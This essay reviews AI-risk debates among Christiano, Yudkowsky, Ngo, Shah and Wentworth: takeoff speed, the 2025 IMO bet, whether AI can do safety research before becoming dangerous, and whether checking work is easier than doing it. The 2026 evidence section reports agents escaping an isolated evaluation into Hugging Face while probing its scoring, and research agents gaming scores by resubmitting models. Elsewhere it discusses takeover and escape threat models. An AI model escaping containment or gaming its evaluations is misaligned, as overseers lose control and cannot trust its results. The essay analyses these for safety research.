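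### The record of past technologies

Both men picked historical examples that suited them, so a systematic count is useful. AI Impacts searched for cases where a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its earlier trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years. Across 38 trends, it found ten events that caused large jumps and had good enough data to trust.

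AI Impacts went looking for trends that might contain jumps, so these figures aren't a base rate. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to survey technologies without that bias and estimated that about 24% had a discontinuity. Shah thought the starting estimate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole way of reasoning was wrong. One of his reasons was that he knew of no fact about AI comparable to nuclear weapons' use of entirely new physics, which gave people grounds to expect a jump before the first weapon was tested.

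Many of the jumps were in a single feature of a technology rather than in its overall value. In the First World War, the German army built the Paris Gun, which fired shells more than 40 kilometers high, about six times the previous record for any man-made object. It frightened Parisians but had little military effect. This suggests that a sudden gain on one AI benchmark need not mean a sudden gain in how much AI can help or harm people. Other jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been improving for years, but the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell suddenly when one could first cross without stopping, because it was much faster than any ship. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, ordinary progress could carry AI across it.

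Even Sempere's higher rate does little to support Yudkowsky's near certainty that takeoff will be sudden. That rate is fairly close to the probability Christiano already gives to a fast takeoff, although a jump in some technology is a much milder event. Yudkowsky's confidence has to come from his beliefs about intelligence, and he has told Christiano that AI worries him more than nuclear weapons or biology because he expects it to be different.

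### What readers concluded

Two measurements suggest that the debate moved readers towards Yudkowsky. Rafael Harth surveyed readers on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), and the median rose from 5 to 7. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the probability of Christiano's claim about doublings fell by about 4 percentage points to 69%.

Alexander summed this up as a win for Christiano in absolute terms and for Yudkowsky in direction. That describes the Metaculus forecast but not the survey, where 5 is neutral and 7 favors Yudkowsky. The two groups also answered different questions, so a reader could find Yudkowsky more persuasive and still expect a four-year doubling. Christiano gave fast takeoff about 30%, so the forecasters' 69% nearly matched his own view.

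### The olympiad bet

Alexander found the direct debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky disappointing because they spent most of it trying to work out where they differed. They wanted predictions for the next five years, but they rarely disagree about the near future. Both expect steady growth, though Yudkowsky expects it to last only until everyone dies. The one clear disagreement they found was about a mathematics contest.

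The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Christiano published the terms of the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky staked their credit as forecasters on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

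The deadline was slightly ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano stated his own terms shortly before the last contest, in a comment on a play-money prediction market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would judge by an AI built before 15 July 2025 and count only complete solutions. A company could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best, but a system could divide its own computing power among different approaches. If the terms had allowed attempts until the end of the year, he would have put the probability at about 10%.

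In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO certified its result. OpenAI had three former medalists grade each proof and required them to agree. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both systems solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Google's system had scored 28 the year before, with more time.

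The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' scores. A team that gets extra time, hints or a choice among several attempts can do far better than under exam conditions, and he declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. This mattered less for the bet, because Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor.

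Neither system solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. It was a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics.

### How far the bet should move anyone

Suppose someone gave Christiano's and Yudkowsky's models equal weight in 2022. Christiano had given an AI gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%, so the win shifts the weights from 50:50 to about 67:33 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold, which Christiano had given a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, the weights would have shifted only to about 52:48 in Christiano's favor.

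Christiano himself originally suggested an update of this size. A commenter called it far too strong because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by something like 1.05, which would move 50:50 to about 51:49. Christiano largely agreed, moved his suggestion to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

Christiano had other reasons to be cautious about the bet. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems, and the bet mostly tested his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. He had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in machine theorem proving, so the bet gave little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

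The calculation also assumes that there are only two models to choose from. Another commenter thought most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and a third gave 30%, on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. Adding that forecast changes the result:

| Forecast of gold | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
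| The commenter, 30% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

Yudkowsky's view now gets slightly less weight, although he won the bet. The gold medals supported people who expected AI to improve quickly at mathematics, and a person can expect that without believing in a sudden takeoff.

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That is consistent only if he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He reasoned that a gold medal would show that engineering effort and social facts, rather than the slow growth of machine learning systems, limit progress. The way the medals came about weakens this reasoning. Christiano had mainly worried that a specialized theorem prover would succeed in an easy year. OpenAI said its system was a general language model, and credited new training methods and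 more computing power during reasoning. That is at least partly the kind of scaling he had contrasted with engineering effort.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, which put the five problems the systems solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. A typical contest has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Google had announced in May that a model had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialized system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI saw the main advance in reliability, because each system submitted a single proof per problem and made no logical errors on five of the problems.

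If so, steady progress reached a fixed threshold in a year when it was unusually easy to reach. That fits both Christiano's general picture, although he lost the bet, and Yudkowsky's warning that smooth progress can produce surprising events. The result surprised forecasters. The market had once stood at 85% but was at 45% shortly before the contest. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of problems.

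Wei also listed how long top human solvers need per problem in four successive tests of AI. The times were about 0.1, 1, 10 and, for the IMO, 100 minutes. On that measure the difficulty rose tenfold at each step, but people working in the field still failed to foresee the last step.

### A heavily funded world

In their debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky focused on a future in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected this and thought that so much investment would lead to far fewer surprises like AlphaGo. Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical, because he thought regulators would make profitable uses of AI hard to deploy. Alexander didn't think this disagreement was the crux, but by 2026 investment had reached that scale, as Christiano had expected.

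Mathematics gives some evidence about whether money made progress smoother. In 2022 few people were working on machine theorem proving, and by 2025 several companies were competing in mathematical AI. Google, OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, all solved the same five IMO problems, Harmonic with a system that writes formal proofs. A professor claimed that one of Google's public models achieved a gold-medal performance without further training, though Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified this. No company had a secret that put it far ahead of the others, which is how Christiano expects a crowded field to look. But progress was faster than he expected. Just before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

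AI has also been helping with AI research since at least 2021, when OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Christiano predicted a period in which AI would be useful for research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's view can also fit such a period if it covers only AI that redesigns itself without people. But his view requires a sudden jump, which becomes less plausible the longer AI does a growing share of the work without one.

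World output isn't growing at anything close to 19% a year. Both men expected ordinary growth at this stage, so the growth rate doesn't yet favor either man's view.

| Observation | Christiano's model | Yudkowsky's model |
|---|---|---|
| World output still growing at an ordinary rate | Expected for now | Expected until the end |
| Surprising new abilities on top of smooth trends | Possible, but rarer as investment grows | Expected |
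| Enormous investment in AI | Expected | Mildly doubted |
| Rival companies reaching the same level together | Expected | Possible until one finds a secret |
| Output doubling over four years, before any one-year doubling | Probable | Denied |

The last row would distinguish the two models most clearly, and Christiano tried to turn it into a bet. He gave at least a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years. That would add at least 46% to output, less than half the doubling he predicts, but Yudkowsky would find even that surprising. Yudkowsky would have years to concede if this happened, whereas if he was right, Christiano would probably have to pay him shortly before the end of the world.

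## Whether AI can help with safety research before it is dangerous

A slow takeoff would give people more time with AI systems that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. How useful that time is depends partly on whether such systems can do safety research. Shah wrote that he thought this was a major crux between himself and Yudkowsky in a January 2022 issue of the Alignment Newsletter on alignment "optimists" and "pessimists", which summarizes the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

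About fifteen minutes into that debate, while he and Yudkowsky were discussing pivotal acts, Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would be so dangerous that it would make more sense to use a less dangerous one for some other pivotal act first. Ngo said that this seemed like a crux for him.

### Yudkowsky's argument as Shah tells it

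AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. In Shah's account, Yudkowsky gave Ngo an argument with four steps:

1. People will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either AI destroys the world, or someone uses AI for a pivotal act before a careless developer destroys it.
2. Both outcomes require plans that change the whole world. The simplest way to get such plans is consequentialist planning, which means forecasting results, looking for obstacles and searching for ways around them. A long list of shallow rules of thumb is unlikely to be enough.
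3. Developers select AI systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that plan like this. The selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power. Catastrophe is therefore the default.
4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to prevent this.

The first step sets a very high standard for useful AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that even in the best case, AGI would be limited to a few groups for three months to two years before too many others had it. Someone would have to use that time to stop the others from getting it. His example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used the example only to show how powerful the act must be.

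### Ngo's proposals and Yudkowsky's answers

Ngo's first proposal was to use AI systems that are too limited to destroy the world. He thought an AI trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so it could be more intelligent than people but much less inclined to act on the world. Such systems might do better alignment research than people can.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI that helped enough to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already. He argued that to solve alignment, it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He compared the proposal to training an AI to drive red cars very well and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

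Yudkowsky did accept that AI might do some very impressive things safely, but he doubted that any of them would save the world. In his example, aliens promise to give us an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It might then be worth building a shallow AI that had memorized a huge number of patterns from mathematical proofs. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

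Ngo also proposed an AI that states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the plan itself is the risk. If the AI planned for a goal slightly different from the one people meant, and they couldn't understand the plan, following it could cause their extinction. Shah drew a more hopeful conclusion, that such an AI would have to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe than one that could act directly. Its plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't realize it would kill them.

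Ngo's other two technical proposals were to constrain how an AI reasons, and to build one whose main aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user. Yudkowsky agreed that such minds are possible. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he thought these restrictions tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning, and that the first AGI probably won't have them.

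Yudkowsky expected that the first usable alignment method, if there ever was one, would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need to think about. He and Ngo disagreed about how much useful work an AI could do under such restrictions.

### The two thresholds

The crux can be stated precisely with two thresholds: U, the ability an AI needs to do decisive safety work, and D, the ability at which it becomes catastrophic under a given safeguard. A better safeguard raises D. If U is below D, there is a range of ability in which AI can do the decisive work and people can still control it.

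Shah finds it "non-trivially probable" that safeguards like Ngo's would prevent extinction up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act, which would put D above U. Yudkowsky thinks U is at or above D with any safeguards people are likely to have.

To help with safety research before it is dangerous, an AI has to be both useful and safe while doing the same job. Yudkowsky complained to Shah that optimists describe such an AI too abstractly for anyone to check this. He said that they imagine it handing over designs for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. These examples don't show that one system could be both that powerful and that safe.

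Putting both thresholds on one scale of ability slightly favors Yudkowsky, because Ngo thought there were at least two kinds of ability. Human brains evolved very little for doing science, so he expected it to be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one equally good at taking over the world. If he was right, how people train an AI affects whether it reaches U or D first. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far scientific ability can go without the other.

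How long the window lasts also depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year, U is 60, and D is 75 for an AI that only states plans. The window then lasts a year and a half, but it would last only about ten days if ability rose by 10 points a week. Slow progress makes an existing window longer, but it can't create one if U is above D.

If D is only 50 for an AI with no safeguards, and ability rises by 10 points a year, a careless developer could cause a catastrophe a year before anyone's AI could do the decisive work. So people may need to coordinate even if Shah is right about safeguards.

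### Where shallow thinking stops

Soares described the crux in nearly the same way in a later session. He thought it concerned how useful "shallow" AI would get before dangerous things happened, and he wouldn't have been surprised if this led back to the argument about gradual progress. Shah made the same connection. He expected an AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

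In that session, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about where shallow methods would stop working. Ngo expected AI to be better at research than a "village idiot" before it reached AGI. Yudkowsky considered the gap between a village idiot and Einstein small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if AI without much general intelligence got past the village idiot but stopped just short of Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that such AI would probably stop below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

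Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble turning this into a test. Ngo suggested giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that rearranging other people's sentences about economics had little to do with science. He thought an AI might even hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, using arguments it had read elsewhere, and still be unable to do science. He also had little faith in peer review, so a favorable review of an AI's paper wouldn't have convinced him. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

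### What the planning aims at

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist planning is frightening, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI capable of it. His second disagreement was about the AI's goal, which he thought had a real chance of being good enough to avoid catastrophe even if nobody put much effort into alignment.

If so, people wouldn't need the window, and it wouldn't matter where U was, because an AI with a good enough goal wouldn't become catastrophic at any level of ability. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the opposite assumption, that selecting for impressive results doesn't determine the AI's goal and that most possible goals are bad. Shah didn't give a detailed reason for his hope in the newsletter, and much of the dispute about it is over whether goals that look good in weaker systems stay good in stronger ones.

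### Whether people will coordinate

Shah's third disagreement was that he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest uses of AI. The debate he was summarizing hardly covered this, but Ngo discussed it at length in a document he shared on 25 September 2021. Yudkowsky and others commented on that document.

Ngo compared possible AI measures with things governments had already done. He guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about the effort it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. He thought banning AI above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much effort as fighting climate change, and a joint American and Chinese AGI project about as much as the Apollo program, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars. He called these estimates "wild speculations".

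Yudkowsky thought the comparison with chemical weapons was wholly wrong because hardly anyone had made money from the equipment for making them, while many countries profit from chips and would have to give up that income. He expected that stopping these countries would require military threats against former allies. Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain that runs through the Dutch company ASML. This persuaded Yudkowsky that controlling AI chips might take an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, although he worried that the control wouldn't last.

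Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID, and possibly as much as into climate change. On reflection, he decided that the measures he had in mind needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Filan, he said he expected a noticeable build-up before AGI but couldn't say whether it would last more than a couple of years. The world had needed decades to take global warming seriously and months or years to react to COVID, so he saw no reason to expect a fast enough response to AI unless people prepared in advance.

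Shah gave no probabilities for his three disagreements. As in the invented example of A and B, a pessimist who came to agree with him on just one would probably move only part of the way towards his conclusion. The disagreements also affect one another, since safeguards may not help if a rival refuses to use them.

### Three accounts of one debate

Scott Alexander published his account, *Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents*, on Astral Codex Ten in the same month as Shah's newsletter. He organized it around the distinction between tools and agents drawn by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. A tool AI does one thing very well, as a chess program does, while an agent AI makes plans to achieve goals. Alexander asked whether tools could keep improving without becoming agents, perhaps to the point where one could carry out a pivotal act.

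| | Shah | Alexander | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why AI might help before it is dangerous | Safeguards raise the intelligence needed to cause extinction | Tools have become very capable without becoming agents | People can train AI for science without training it to gain power |
| What makes AI dangerous | High-impact planning aimed at a bad goal | Becoming an agent | Mostly training AI to achieve long-term goals |
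| Coordination | One of three reasons for optimism | Barely discussed | Discussed in detail |
| Where the writer ended up | More optimistic than Yudkowsky | Less convinced by the argument for tools | More worried than before |

Alexander imagined a version of GPT-3 that is infinitely good at continuing text. If someone gave it the opening of a paper that solved alignment, it should be able to write the rest. But it could also write an accurate account of what a malevolent superintelligence would do next, so it must contain a complete model of one. That model would become an agent if connected to the outside world, and Alexander thought Yudkowsky feared that training could make this connection by accident.

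Drexler's argument had once convinced Alexander, but Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind. Alexander noticed, however, that the debate had dealt with concepts rather than probabilities. He ended by saying he didn't know whether there was a range of intelligence in which a boxed AI could do useful things but couldn't escape, or how likely the first such AI was to be in that range. This is almost the same question as whether U is below D. When Alexander asked him, Yudkowsky replied that a plan that seems 99% likely to work, even to a careful pessimist, has perhaps a 50% chance in real life. He gave a plan less than a 1% chance if an optimist thought it was 60% likely to work.

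Ngo's corrections suggest that "tool" is a poor description of his proposal. He asked Shah to remove the term "narrow AI" because he meant every system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some that are generally intelligent. He pointed out that people are generally intelligent and can't destroy the world. A reader who knew only Alexander's account might think Ngo was proposing to rely on something like a chess program, a proposal Yudkowsky could answer more easily.

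Alexander found Yudkowsky persuasive about planning, but Ngo found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. Ngo came to think AI was riskier because of his doubts about governance instead.

### Whether Yudkowsky accepted Shah's summary

Shah emailed a draft to Ngo and Yudkowsky on 6 November 2021. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* includes the replies. Yudkowsky objected to the words "his main argument", in line with his request to everyone who summarized the debate. Shah then asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot, or hardly at all because he had several other arguments. The published version attributes the argument to Yudkowsky only "in this dialogue", without claiming that it contains his crux.

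In his draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered it plausible, though unlikely, that limited AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". He said that the danger comes from how powerful the work is, whatever method the AI uses, and that asking a safely weak system to save the world is nearly always like asking for "nonwet water". Shah explained that he had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's own notes, which listed the idea among the more plausible miracles. Shah offered a stronger sentence, which went into the newsletter.

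Yudkowsky also rejected a line that had him conceding that an AI that only states plans might be a small improvement. He saw no significant improvement in safety if people could save the world by following the plans, and he considered the AI strategically no different from a rock if the plans were too weak for that. The newsletter leaves out the concession but still contains a sentence about selection failing to constrain an AI's goals, although Yudkowsky had said of similar wording that he didn't think in those terms.

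The summary is an unusually reliable account of Yudkowsky's answers, because he corrected it and Shah used most of the corrections. The crux is less well supported, since it appears in the part where Shah gives his own opinion. But it fits well with the stronger wording Yudkowsky insisted on, because if an AI is almost certainly dangerous by the time it makes a difference, then U is at or above D.

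### How far Ngo and Shah can stand in for Christiano

Ngo follows Christiano most closely on human evolution. He described his explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and people as a more specific version of Christiano's. In his account, people have bigger brains, a few small adaptations for learning from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. Chimpanzees had no such culture, so evolution hardly selected them for using one. AI learns from human culture from the start of training, so Ngo didn't expect it to gain suddenly from culture as people had.

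Ngo was less confident in Christiano's research. He thought most of the risk came from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward an AI for achieving long-term goals. Iterated amplification would reduce this risk by making it more useful to train AI on limited tasks, but Ngo didn't think it directly addressed the hardest case. He also wanted to see how Christiano would train AI to solve hard scientific problems. One idea was to train it on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, but this seemed to him to include a "quite magical" step.

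In 2019, Shah mostly agreed with Christiano about how much weight MIRI's arguments deserve, but his three disagreements with Yudkowsky don't depend on amplification. He and Ngo can represent Christiano's view on whether AI could help with safety research before it becomes dangerous, but not his view on how people should use that help.

Christiano's plan needs AI help with safety research even more than theirs does, but in small steps. Helping to make a slightly stronger AI safe could take much less ability than a pivotal act. In the terms used here, Christiano needs U to be below D in every round, with U higher each time. He would have to show that this always holds, since one round where it fails would be enough to make Yudkowsky's case.

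### Evidence from 2026

In their later session, Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't start writing correct science papers, and he mostly thought the same about a larger GPT-5 built in the same way. If people did get correct papers out of shallow AI over the next five years, he suspected that the AI would have learned something deep along the way. But he couldn't absolutely rule out a skilled AI scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

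Five years later, AI can do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to correct ten known faults in smaller models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and score it on several tests.

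Each test was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't get a good score by fixing only the easiest test. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 90% on another would score 60%, the square root of 0.4 × 0.9, and a method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero overall. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

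Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea but couldn't test and revise it. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and for each of these the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each of their results was the best of about 150 scored methods. Still, the agents' search cost only about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

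In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, while the released model, with all of Anthropic's usual safety training, scored 72%. This is close to what Christiano needs in each round, where a weaker AI helps make a stronger one safe. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve that same audit score, and the early version had already received some safety training.

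The agents worked somewhat like Yudkowsky's shallow scientist. They tried many ideas quickly and usually settled on an approach already common in the literature. For one fault, 98% of their methods were variations on a single known technique. Working this way is enough when a test can show within an hour whether an idea worked. So the experiment shows that AI can be useful below D, but the work was far from decisive. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to research that is hard to supervise.

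*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on research without a score to improve. The central questions came from two unpublished AI papers, and each went to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

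The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgment was poor. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. When automated reviewers criticized a paper, the agent added caveats and carried on. Neither agent spent half of its budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same faults.

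If decisive safety work requires this kind of judgment, U was above the ability of the systems the study tested. But the study tested only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and newer models have appeared since. The results also can't show how far above those systems U is, or whether an AI would reach D before U.

Other events in 2026 bear on D. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

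The break-in suggests that isolation raises D by less than the people relying on it assumed. It also shows that an AI can cause harm while pursuing a trivial goal, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that powerful work is dangerous whatever its purpose. But the break-in wasn't a catastrophe, so D was still above what those agents could do in those conditions.

This evidence suggests that both U and D were above the ability of the systems involved, but it can't show which is lower. To find out, people would need to see AI do open-ended safety research that made a real difference, be able to check that research, and know that their safeguards worked against an AI trying to defeat them. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and noted that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

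## Whether checking an AI's work is easier than doing it

If people hand safety research to AI, they need a way to tell its good work from its bad. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could score each idea quickly, but many questions in alignment have no such score. In June 2024, John Wentworth guessed that Christiano considers it generally easy to check that a solution is good. Wentworth disagrees, and thought that if he shared this view, he would agree with Christiano about most other things.

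### From refrigerators to takeoff

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth believes that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so companies have little reason to fix them. He thinks Christiano believes such faults are rare. The two had already argued about whether one kind of portable air conditioner was an example.

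The same belief affects how far people can rely on each other's work. Wentworth thinks large organizations are deeply dysfunctional, and guesses that Christiano considers them mostly efficient and reasonably faithful to their customers. Wentworth says his main response to HCH is "to run away screaming". HCH is Christiano's idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves, with delegation at every level.

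He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong the way household goods do. People don't fully understand what they want from it or which features to examine, so the work would have faults that are important but not obvious. If checking were generally easy, he says, handing the work to AI would make complete sense.

Wentworth also expects a fairly sudden takeoff. If buyers can't recognize bad products, including software, the world must contain many improvements that nobody has made. He therefore expects that soon after AIs become better than people at writing numerical algorithms, they will make AI several orders of magnitude more efficient. One reader didn't see how this prediction followed. To them, the size of the jump seemed to depend on how much better the first such AIs would be than human programmers, and weaker AIs might make many of the improvements earlier.

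Wentworth puts the probability that Christiano is right about checking at approximately zero. But he thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it. So in his model, delegation can succeed even if checking is generally hard.

### The companion post on shared concepts

Wentworth's other post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses the term there to mean that most human concepts can be translated faithfully and fairly briefly into the concepts a powerful AI thinks in. Wentworth accepts the hypothesis and thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it.

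If the hypothesis is false, a powerful AI told to keep humans alive would act on its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits that concept and uses fewer resources. People couldn't reliably give the AI their values or instructions, and could learn little by studying its internals. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right.

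Yudkowsky appears to reply that he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct thought about electrons in an AI, but that he expects AI and human concepts to differ much more when they depend on the thinker. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. He counts human values and corrigibility among the concepts that depend on the thinker.

Together, the two posts imply that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about both beliefs, and that each shares one of them with Wentworth:

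| | Checking is generally easy | Checking is often hard |
|---|---|---|
| AI concepts translate into ours | Christiano | Wentworth |
| AI concepts don't translate | Nobody | Yudkowsky |

Christiano's place in this table is doubtful. In 2022 he wrote that getting an AI to reveal what it is really thinking may be hard, and that there is a significant probability that everyone will die because nobody solved this problem. Someone who assumed that an AI's concepts translate into ours would probably be less worried.

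The two beliefs also affect each other. People have to understand the concepts an AI uses to check its reasoning, so if Yudkowsky came to accept the natural abstraction hypothesis, he would also have some reason to think checking its reasoning was easier. People can check the AI's output without understanding those concepts, just as they can test whether a bridge holds without knowing how its designer thinks.

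### Four claims about checking

The discussion of Wentworth's post ran together four claims:

- Comparison: checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
- Ease: checking it is easy.
- Coverage: people can check most of the properties that matter.
- Survival: people can check every property that has to hold for them to stay alive.

None of the first three guarantees the last. Checking could take a year and still be much easier than work that took a century. People could also check 99 of 100 important properties and die because of a problem with the one they didn't check.

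| | Comparison | Ease | Coverage | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | True | True for sitting, false for years of use | Disputed | Usually true |
| Refrigerator | True | False for finding the best one | Disputed | Usually true |
| Outsourced code | Disputed | Often false | Depends on the job | False if one hidden hole could be fatal |
| Formal proof | Usually true | True with a computer | True for validity only | Depends on what people use it for |

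One commenter thought the chair was a strange example, because anyone can tell that a chair is comfortable and hardly anyone can make one. Wentworth answered that he often gets a sore neck at his desk and has to work out that the screen is at a bad angle. He doesn't notice the problem when he sits down, because people automatically adjust to an awkward position. So checking a chair is easier than making one, even though some of the properties Wentworth cares about are not easy to check.

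A buyer can check whether a refrigerator keeps food cold. Wentworth wants to know whether it is the best refrigerator for him by his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to check that. Either way, he is better off buying one than building one.

Code is a harder case. If a contractor sends Wentworth a large C program, he can't easily tell whether it does what he wants or has security holes. Formal verification tools compare a program with an exact description of what it should do, but writing that description can take as much work as writing the program. Another commenter pointed out that programmers can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else wrote.

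How easy it is to check work also depends on how much of the project the check covers. One programmer in the comments said he could approve a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could build it. But he often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature without knowing the whole plan, and he couldn't judge whether it had been worth building until people had used it for months.

### What P versus NP can settle

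People sometimes use computer science to support the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a lock might open only for certain settings of 50 switches. There are about 10^15 combinations to search, but testing one takes a moment. Most experts believe that some problems in NP aren't in P, which would make those problems easier to check than to solve. Wentworth gives a 10–15% chance that the two classes are the same.

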